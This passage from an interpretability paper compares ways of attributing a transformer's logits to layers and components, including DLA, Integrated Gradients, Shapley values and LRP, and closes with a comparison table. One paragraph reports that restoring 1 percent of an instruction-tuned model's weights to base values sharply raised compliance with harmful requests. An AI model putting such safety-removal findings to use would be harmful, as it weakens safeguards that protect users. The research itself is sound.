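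Neither measure tests whether scores account for a single output. Both use only the order of the scores, so in the example with three components, scores of 3, 2 and −4 would perform the same as scores of 30, 2 and −1. Both also average over many prompts, while an additive attribution explains one prediction. DLA could rank low on this benchmark and still divide a particular logit exactly.

A ranking can be very useful for changing a model. Arora and colleagues used a version of their method to rank the differences between the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and those of its base model, the version before instruction training. Restoring 1 percent of the weights to their base values raised a measure of compliance with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on grade-school maths fell only from 81.0 to 79.5 percent. The experiment did not require the scores to sum to a particular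 total.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about input attribution. It argues that a method can be useful without being complete, and that researchers should evaluate each method together with the question it is supposed to answer.

### Additive does not mean linear

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises a different objection, about the residual stream itself. Hewitt accepts that a late state is the sum of earlier writes but denies that this helps researchers much. When an experimenter adds a vector $v$ to the stream at some layer, the later layers respond nonlinearly, so their writes change as well. If the stream were linear in the useful sense, the final state would instead change by $v$ or by some simple function of it.

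Hewitt adds that any network is linear in a trivial sense. In a network without residual connections, the final state is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others. If such a sum justified an interpretability method, it would justify the method for every network.

The argument is correct about interventions and intermediate states. The logit lens therefore needs empirical support, because intermediate states have no linear connection to the output. The additive structure alone also isn't enough to predict what will happen when someone edits what a layer writes to the residual stream.

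DLA leaves the forward pass unchanged and requires much less, only that the step from the final state to the logits be linear. Hewitt grants that predictions are log-linear in the last layer, meaning that the logits are a linear function of its output. Strictly, this is true only after the final normalisation, but holding the normalisation's divisor fixed makes that step linear too.

The example of a network without residual connections doesn't undermine DLA either. In such a network, DLA would attribute the whole logit to the last layer, which is exact but uninformative. In a transformer, many layers' writes reach the readout directly, so the split contains information about the particular prediction.

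Hewitt also argues that an MLP block's output isn't a linear combination of its neurons' output vectors, because a normalisation follows. This applies only to models that normalise the block's output, and in those models, freezing that normalisation's divisor as well lets the output be split across neurons again.

The objection applies more strongly to methods that pass credit back through earlier layers, because their sums describe a network with frozen attention weights and gates. Experiments are needed to show how well those sums describe the real network's response to a change.

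### Comparison of the methods

In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, and "linear" refers to weighted sums of different outputs of the same model. Almost every method is linear in this sense, including simple removal, so linearity barely distinguishes them. The methods differ more in what their scores explain and whether those scores include the response of later layers.

| Method | What it explains | Complete | Linear | Effects through later layers | Cost |
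|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | A logit or logit difference | Yes, with embedding and biases included | Yes | No | One forward pass |
| Removing a write, live divisor | Change in logit or probability | No | Yes | No | One forward pass and $L$ extra readouts |
| IG-Lens (telescoping) | Change in probability from a baseline | Yes | Yes | No | One forward pass and one readout per chosen layer, plus one for the baseline |
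| Integrated Gradients over writes | Change in logit or probability from a baseline | Yes | Yes | No | One forward pass and about 20 to 300 readout gradients |
| Shapley value, fixed writes | Change in logit or probability from a baseline | Yes | Yes | No | $2^L$ readouts, or about $L$ per sampled order |
| Removing a layer and rerunning | Change in any output | No | Yes | Yes | $L$ extra forward passes |
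| Shapley value with reruns | Change in any output from a baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | $2^L$ forward passes, or about $L$ per sampled order |
| Conductance | Change in output between two inputs | Within one layer, not across layers | Yes | Yes | One forward and backward pass per step |
| LRP | A logit or logit difference | Yes, with biases included | Yes | Yes, with attention weights and gates frozen | One forward and backward pass |
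| AttnLRP | A logit or logit difference | No, some credit leaks | Yes | Yes, including credit for attention weights | One forward and backward pass |
| DePass | A logit or logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes, with attention weights frozen | One forward pass that carries a vector for every component |
| Matryoshka Attribution | An ordering of components for a task | No | No | Yes | 500 to 5,000 training examples, each with a forward and backward pass |
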